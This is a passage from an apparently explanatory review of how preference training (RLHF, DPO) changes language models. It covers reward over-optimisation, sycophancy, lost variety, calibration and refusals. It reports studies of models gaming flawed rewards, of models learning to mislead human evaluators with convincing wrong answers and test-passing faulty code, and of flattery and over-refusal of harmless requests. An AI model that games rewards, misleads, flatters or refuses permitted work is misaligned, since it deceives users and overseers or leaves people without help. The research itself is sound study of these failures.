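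Evidence on whether stronger KL penalties help is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak with the weakest penalty, but at most 0.007 with penalties ten or fifty times as strong. But strong penalties can prevent real improvement. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, answers to general questions shrank from 230 tokens to 120, and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary PPO 45% of the time.

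A KL penalty also does not correct the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the policy still maximises the wrong reward, just over a smaller range of answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested an alternative that discourages steep gradients during training. This method beat the KL penalty, particularly when the reward model was weak.

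More comparisons improve the reward model. When Wang and colleagues used best-of-64, the share of the proxy gain without a matching gold gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should help further. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula gives an extra gain of b × d × ln k. Each doubling of the number of rounds would therefore add about 0.69bd.

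Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) tested this over four rounds with small models and a gold model supplying the labels. Over-optimisation shrank each round, but for most methods the improvement faded after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was also safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Fresh labels still contain any bias that the labellers share.

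Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect, but the results depend heavily on their quality. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write criteria for each prompt and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. When GPT-4.1 saw only the prompts, the trained model won 31% of comparisons with a stronger Qwen model on one set of general prompts, below the 36% from supervised fine-tuning alone. When GPT-4.1 refined the criteria by identifying what distinguished several excellent answers from one another, the win rate rose to 40%. On medical prompts it rose from 22% to 34%. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, so the results don't show whether people would agree. *CARE* (2026) argues that criteria fixed before training become less accurate as the model changes, and its method repairs them during training when a top-scoring answer is found to exploit them.

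Verifiable rewards replace the learned reward model with an automatic check. Wang and colleagues examined three series of public models, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, at successive stages of training. In all three, the use of formatting such as lists and headings rose in the preference stage and stayed flat in the final stage, which used verifiable rewards. But an automatic check can still reward the wrong thing. In the gradient regularisation experiments, a small Qwen model trained on school mathematics problems received one reward for correct answers and another for correct formatting. Without regularisation, training optimised the formatting reward too far, and the model's answers became less accurate.

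## Why training on preferences can make models agree too much

A reward model that overrates agreement leads to sycophancy, just as one that overrates long answers leads to padding. Agreement is harder to correct for than length because agreeing with the user is often right. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot to tell a six-year-old how the Apollo astronauts saw the Great Wall of China from the Moon. A sycophantic answer would tell the story, while a better one would first gently explain to the parent that the wall isn't visible from there. If labellers often prefer the sycophantic answer, RLHF may teach the chatbot to agree.

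### How researchers measure sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues define a model's sycophancy as the average probability that it endorses a user's view when that view is false. They exclude errors that the model makes without a hint of what the user thinks. Researchers therefore usually ask the model the same question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, devised four tests of sycophancy. In these tests, the user said they liked or disliked a piece of work before asking for feedback on it, suggested a wrong answer to a question, challenged correct answers with "Are you sure?", or asked for an analysis of a poem while naming the wrong poet. All five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, deferred to the user to some extent. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted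 to a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers have long since replaced all five models, so these results are historical.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated three of the tests on GPT-5.4-mini, both with no special instructions and with instructions to be more or less agreeable. Even when told to put agreement ahead of accuracy, the model wrongly changed its answer in only 9.7% of cases when the user suggested a wrong one and 15.4% when the user asked if it was sure. But with no special instructions, its feedback became more positive in about 95% of cases (excluding ties) when the user claimed to like the work. In another test, where the user pressed a wrong answer over several turns, its final accuracy was 59.6%. A single sycophancy score can be misleading, because a model can resist one kind of pressure and give in to another.

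### What labellers' choices reward

To find out whether human choices encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public comparisons. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the gap between two answers' scores is a weighted sum of these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

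Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer a labeller preferred. The effect was still modest, because no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, with everything else equal. Labellers also favoured truthful answers.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared correct answers with persuasive false ones. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write answers endorsing them, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a reward model. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher 45% of the time.

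Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, also tended to choose the explained correction, but they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so those who chose a false answer probably did so because it fooled them or they already believed it, not just because they liked being agreed with.

These experiments don't show how often labellers reward the wrong kind of agreement in ordinary data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. They did this for Anthropic's comparisons, Community Alignment, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed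 more than the other answer, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public comparisons | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, people favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena's visitors did the opposite, and Community Alignment's participants slightly preferred less agreement with invalid moral claims. In all three datasets, both answers most often agreed with the claim to the same degree. People's choices therefore don't show a general taste for flattery, and their preference for agreement depends on who is judging and what they are asked to do.

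Labellers who care only about accuracy can still teach a reward model to favour agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. If most users in a dataset are right, these labellers will mostly choose answers that agree with the user, and the reward model may then learn that agreement is good in general. This can't fully explain Sharma and colleagues' result, because their analysis held truthfulness constant, but GPT-4 judged the truthfulness and may have missed some errors.

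### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues use the exact solution for the best policy to calculate how a biased reward changes behaviour. Let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. For any prompt x:

change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(A(x, y), exp(r(x, y)/β)) / Z(x)

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r(x, y)/β) than correcting ones, and negative when they have a lower one. Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over all the starting model's answers. Training therefore makes the policy agree more whenever agreeing answers have the higher exponentiated reward. (As before, β here is the inverse of Shapira and colleagues' β.)

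Suppose the starting model agrees with the story about the Great Wall 40% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1, every correction scores 0, and β is 1. The exponentiated rewards are then 2.72 and 1. Agreeing answers have a total weight of 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 and corrections have 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the trained policy agrees 1.09/1.69 of the time, or about 64%. The covariance formula gives the same increase, 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.69 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points.

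| Agreement before training | Score advantage of agreeing answers | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +1 | 64% | 83% |
| 40% | −1 | 20% | 8% |
| 1% | +1 | 3% | 7% |

A smaller β strengthens whichever behavior the reward favors. If corrections score higher than agreement, the same training reduces sycophancy. A starting model that almost never endorses the false claim also stays fairly safe from sycophancy, even with a biased reward, because there is little agreement to amplify.

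When optimisation is weak, training raises agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections, and lowers it if their average is lower. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to rare answers with very high scores, which can reverse the result. Suppose agreement starts at 40%, all agreeing answers score 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so weak optimisation (β = 5) raises agreement to 43%. Stronger optimisation (β = 0.5) favours the high-scoring corrections and lowers agreement to 11%. Similarly, a few false agreeing answers with very high scores could raise agreement even when corrections have the higher average.

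The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If labellers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in average scores equals the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning, where the odds are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.09 lower, because the absurd answer's very negative log-odds outweigh the small positive log-odds of the other nine.

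### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers, adding either a user's mistaken guess or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

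They then used best-of-N on answers from a different model. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the other prompts. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how common the bias is in commercial training, where developers may use much larger reward models and different data. The researchers also produced the two groups of answers by instructing a model either to support the user or to be accurate, so some of the difference in scores may come from an encouraging or confident style rather than from agreement.

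The results also help explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. Answers selected by best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model were less likely to repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poets and to adjust its feedback to their tastes. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

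### Whether users prefer chatbots that agree

Recent experiments suggest that people often dislike being challenged, but that making an ordinary chatbot more flattering doesn't reliably make them like it more.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either did or didn't affirm their actions. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet participants trusted the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers two of the experiments, reports that participants also rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher.

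People also choose agreeable chatbots when they can compare them. In a study reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say their choice had given the most useful advice.

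Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People trusted the version told to put accuracy first less than the ordinary version (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5), and found it less respectful and less satisfying. But the two versions told to be more agreeable did no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of cases on three benchmarks.

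In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), making a chatbot more sycophantic made people like it less. The experiment gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. For a second version, told to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. Users found the second version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

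People who started with opposite leanings ended up closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot than people who decided alone, even though its arguments were one-sided. They also became more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

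The results probably differ because the studies compared different chatbots and covered different subjects. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that didn't, in disputes where people want to feel justified. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly sycophantic chatbot with a very sycophantic one, on decisions where useful information is obviously valuable. None of these studies trained a model on the ratings. Their findings matter for RLHF when a developer rewards a model for pleasing its users, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update.

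### Whether better feedback can prevent it

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that sycophancy is built into preference training. Whether one answer is better than another depends on many interacting factors, such as accuracy, tone and how much the user already knows, but a comparison reduces these to one choice. Because agreement tends to go with quality, a model can learn to agree instead of learning what people value, and more comparisons can't solve this. Quan Cheng therefore recommends asking labellers what is wrong with an answer, because errors are easier to define and check.

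Collecting more of the same comparisons won't remove a bias that labellers share, but other sets of comparisons may not have that bias. Community Alignment shows almost no overall preference for agreement, and the public reward models favoured corrections on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts. Asking labellers what is wrong with a response doesn't help when they don't know. Someone who believes that astronauts saw the Great Wall from the Moon will mark a correction of this belief as an error.

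Current chatbots also differ widely in how often they wrongly agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models about 3,300 messages containing claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. The share of answers that wrongly agreed ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. A model that challenged everyone would also do well on this measure, so a low rate doesn't prove good judgement. Still, the range suggests that preference training doesn't make severe sycophancy inevitable.

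Developers can change who gives the labels and what those labellers reward. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who write the prompts give more biased labels than other people do, because they are more likely to share the misconception in the prompt. Nobody has tested this, though a developer could do so by having both groups judge the same pairs. Project Lily separates prompt writing from labelling and tells contractors to penalise flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how often labellers reward agreement with valid and invalid claims, then giving more weight to examples where a correction is needed. They haven't trained a model on data adjusted this way.

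Changing the reward model's instructions can help too. Before each conversation, Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Claude 2's reward model then selected more truthful answers in best-of-N sampling, but it still fell well short of an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. They also cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples.

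Replacing labellers with an AI judge may not reduce sycophancy if the judge's instructions reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, the researchers trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the rubric and another with a rubric that rewarded the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the original rubrics wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposite rubrics. The original rubric produced more wrongful agreement for all 20 qualities. But the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce this effect, and with 20 randomly chosen ones the direction varied.

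A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement: β times the logarithm of the ratio between the average exponentiated rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. In the example where agreement rose from 40% to 64%, a penalty of 1 cancels the advantage of agreeing answers and keeps agreement at 40%. Reducing sycophancy below its starting level would require a larger penalty.

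Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic. The method depends on reliably detecting agreement with a false claim, which is difficult when the user only hints at a belief or the answer endorses it by omission. If the detector missed half of the agreeing answers in the example, agreement would rise from 40% to 55%. Nearly three quarters of the agreeing answers would then be ones the detector had missed, so training would have taught the policy a form of sycophancy that is harder to detect.

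Besides training, information about the user can affect how much a chatbot agrees. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The profiles were synthetic and closely related to the questions, so the effect in everyday use is probably smaller. But a developer that tests a model only on anonymous questions could miss sycophancy that appears once the chatbot is given stored information about its users.

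Instructions given to the finished chatbot can reduce excessive agreement. In Naveed and Fain's multi-turn test, telling GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first raised its final accuracy from 59.6% to 81.9%, with little change in its general knowledge. However, people trusted this version less and found it less satisfying. The instructions changed its tone as well as how readily it disagreed, so correcting people more warmly might avoid some of the loss in trust and satisfaction. Until someone tests that, developers who train on user ratings risk undoing the gain in accuracy.

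## Experiments on other changes in behaviour

Researchers have looked for many changes besides sycophancy by comparing models before and after training. But a finished chatbot has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and training on verifiable rewards, and any of these could explain how it differs from its base model. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need versions of the model from just before and just after that stage. They also need to know whether people or other models made the preference judgements, because much recent preference data comes from models.

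### InstructGPT's gains and losses

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had supplied none of its training data. Labellers preferred even the version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, but supervised fine-tuning accounted for part of this gain. Only the difference between the supervised model and the RLHF model shows the effect of training on human comparisons.

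Customers had written the prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which gave it an advantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts written for GPT-3. Labellers also compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3, each fine-tuned on a different public collection of language tasks, and preferred InstructGPT in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Those collections consist mostly of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, which customers seldom requested.

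InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvement small. The 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

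When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, it was no less toxic, and when asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The model had become better at following instructions, as one would expect after labellers put helpfulness first. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

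The losses were on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of choosing plausible continuations (HellaSwag) and translation from French. After the researchers mixed next-token prediction back into the training, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind on the others. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, since it sharply reduced the reward and scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered.

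### The preference stage in Olmo 3

A much newer example is Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released in versions from every stage of training. The preference stage used DPO, and the final stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the following scores for the 32-billion-parameter chat model.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After final stage |
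|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Harder mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

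Preference training raised the chat score more than any other stage. The final stage raised scores on hard mathematics the most, but lowered the chat score by about ten points. These results partly fit Lambert's view that preference training mainly governs style. But preference training also added 12 to 15 points in mathematics and programming, which style alone can't easily explain.

These gains came from automated rather than human judgements. Many of the pairs followed the DeltaQwen rule that Melikidze and colleagues tested, which always treats the larger Qwen 3 model's answer as the better one. A GPT model judged other pairs.

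Ettinger and colleagues also found that a model learned something from comparing good and bad answers that it didn't learn from imitating the good ones. They started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Training it to imitate the larger Qwen model's answers lowered the average to 64.5. Training it with DPO to prefer those answers to the small model's raised the average to 72.9, although its score for following exact instructions fell by 4.5 points.

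In another experiment, they added the two later training stages separately and together. The average score was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with verifiable rewards added and 74.1 with both. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Less varied answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, isolated the effect of human comparisons on the variety of a model's outputs. (This Kirk is not the lead researcher on PRISM-X.) They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then with PPO, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

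The RLHF model's 16 summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, but about as likely to contradict one another. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests the model had settled into a general style. In an initial test on models trained to follow instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

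GPT-4, used in place of human judges, also rated the RLHF model's summaries above the supervised model's, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which neither model had trained on. The quality of both models' summaries fell by about the same amount from Reddit to news, so RLHF didn't make the skill transfer better there. RLHF did improve transfer when the instruction-following models had to carry out requests with several steps.

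In theory, optimising a reward should reduce variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that without a KL penalty, a policy maximises its reward by giving the highest-scoring answer every time. Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made the summaries of each post even more alike, although it should have preserved variety. Something about the training process, and not only the objective, probably narrowed the answers.

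Labellers' tastes may also contribute. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar text, and that a learned reward therefore includes a bonus for predictability:

r(x, y) = true quality + α × ln π₀(y|x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that a base model gives the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. Predictable answers may also be clearer, though, so the preference may not all be bias.

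Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy raises the reference model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β, in addition to the usual effect of true quality. Suppose a base model begins the Moon-landing story with "Once upon a time" 60% of the time and "Imagine you are in a rocket" 40%, and that both openings are equally good. If α and β are both 0.5, γ is 2 and the first opening's share rises to 69%. If β is 0.1 instead, γ is 6 and the share rises to 92%. The HelpSteer estimates can't be used directly in this formula, because the researchers measured predictability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

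### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through three 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
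|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, which used answers from only two other models. The chat model learned from a broader set of examples and lost less at that stage, but DPO then removed much of what remained. The two models ended up with similar variety, so someone comparing only the finished models could easily have attributed both losses to preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that the effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on the model and the data, and can be to increase variety.

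Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept nearly all their variety, but they were less reliable. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the reasoning model and 80% for the chat model.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, about 60% on mathematics and 83% on following exact instructions. They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-trained models give more varied high-quality answers than other models. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, DPO made the reasoning model's output more predictable, but it also helped the model solve more competition problems when it had up to 32 attempts at each.

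In creative writing, variety is valuable in itself. Karouzos and colleagues found that an AI judge preferred the reasoning and chat models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of about seven distinct ones, while 16 from either trained model contained the equivalent of fewer than three. The reasoning model also lost 78% of its variety on PRISM's prompts, many of which concern contested values. The measure doesn't show which viewpoints disappeared.

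Users can recover some of this variety by changing the prompt. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a chatbot told the same joke each of the five times it was asked for one about coffee. When asked once for five jokes and the probability of each, it gave five different ones. Across creative writing tasks, this kind of prompt increased variety by 1.6 to 2.1 times. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes after training can't solve the problem alone, but they tested removing the model's written reasoning, which is very different from changing the prompt.

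Olmo 3, a model from 2025, also lost variety, but its preference data came from other models. The evidence that human comparisons cause this loss still comes mainly from the 2023 summaries.

### Confidence and accuracy

Training that favours predictable answers could also make a model overconfident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Suppose a well-calibrated base model gives one of two answers a probability of 70%, and training sharpens its probabilities with a γ of 3. The probability of that answer rises to 93%, but the answer is no more likely to be right.

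The best-known measurement of calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated and the post-trained model much less so. The comparison covered all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training on human preferences. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, says more cautiously that RLHF models "may lose this calibration" as their probabilities shift towards the most likely answers.

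A model can assign overconfident probabilities and still hedge in its wording. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge because they had told labellers to reward humility. Different instructions might have taught it to sound too certain. Researchers testing calibration therefore have to specify whether they are measuring the model's probabilities or the confidence of its wording.

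The newer evidence is indirect. One way to estimate a chatbot's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. On school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the reasoning model's by only 0.4. The reasoning model was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical and so added little independent evidence. On TruthfulQA, the most common answer was less accurate than a single answer for every model, because the most common answer was often a misconception.

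Agreement between a chatbot's answers can therefore be a poor guide to whether they are right. But neither this experiment nor the Olmo 3 scores by stage measure calibration directly, so they can't show whether the loss of calibration seen in GPT-4 also occurs in these newer models.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Labellers reward answers that look right to them, so RLHF could teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs.

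The researchers trained both models with PPO. For the stories, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

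Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written each answer. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes for each question about a story, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Before PPO | After PPO | Change in approval of all answers |
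|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Evaluators approved more answers, although accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models' made-up evidence was more believable, and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more tests, so they weren't being lazier.

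When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than PPO itself, caused the problem. The programming experiment wasn't RLHF in the strict sense, because its reward only imitated how people check code.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the story task. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models weren't given the stories. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could reward little except persuasive argument. This is an extreme version of the problem Lang and colleagues describe, where labellers see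 only part of what they are judging.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, full stories and a newer Llama 3.1 model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on the full stories.

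The human study wasn't repeated with the corrected model, so nobody knows whether its remaining mistakes would fool people more often. Even if they did, better accuracy could outweigh the harm. Suppose evaluators accepted wrong answers at the rates in the Chatbot Arena row. Out of every 100 answers, they would accept about 24 wrong ones before training, when accuracy is 49% (46.7% of 51), and about 20 afterwards, when accuracy is 72% (70.2% of 28).

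Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but argue that the original experiment gives little evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect. They also found that the programming task cut off roughly a third of the prompts, but they didn't rerun it. The increases in the table are therefore best read as what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has enough information. They haven't been reproduced on a model from 2025 or 2026.

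### Refusing requests

A chatbot can refuse too little or too much, and a single safety score may not show which. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 15% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and 5%. If half the requests are harmful, both models respond correctly 90% of the time, but the first would frustrate ordinary users more and the second would help more people do harm.

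RLHF can make a model more or less cautious, depending on what the labellers reward. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first, and the model became more likely than GPT-3 to write toxic text on request. Models trained on Anthropic's early harmlessness data, by contrast, recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Olmo 3 provides more recent figures, but only as one overall safety score. The 32-billion-parameter chat model scored 92.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 88.9 after preference training and 89.5 at the end of training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.5, 89.9 and 87.6 at the same stages. Both models scored highly before preference training, so supervised fine-tuning or earlier training must have produced most of this behaviour. The later changes are small and inconsistent, and they don't show how training on human comparisons would change a 2026 chatbot's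 refusals.

### How to isolate human preferences

Open models let researchers study each training stage separately, and their developers don't all use the same order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists versions of Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 from successive stages. Olmo's developers apply DPO before the final reinforcement learning, while Apertus's apply it after a round of reinforcement learning. Comparing these models could help show whether an effect comes from DPO itself or from when it is applied, although the models also differ in their data.

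Researchers can also start from one supervised model and change only the preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) did this with Olmo 3. Training on pairs judged by GPT led to less sycophantic agreement than training on pairs in which the larger Qwen model's answer was always treated as better. The two sets also contained different answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.

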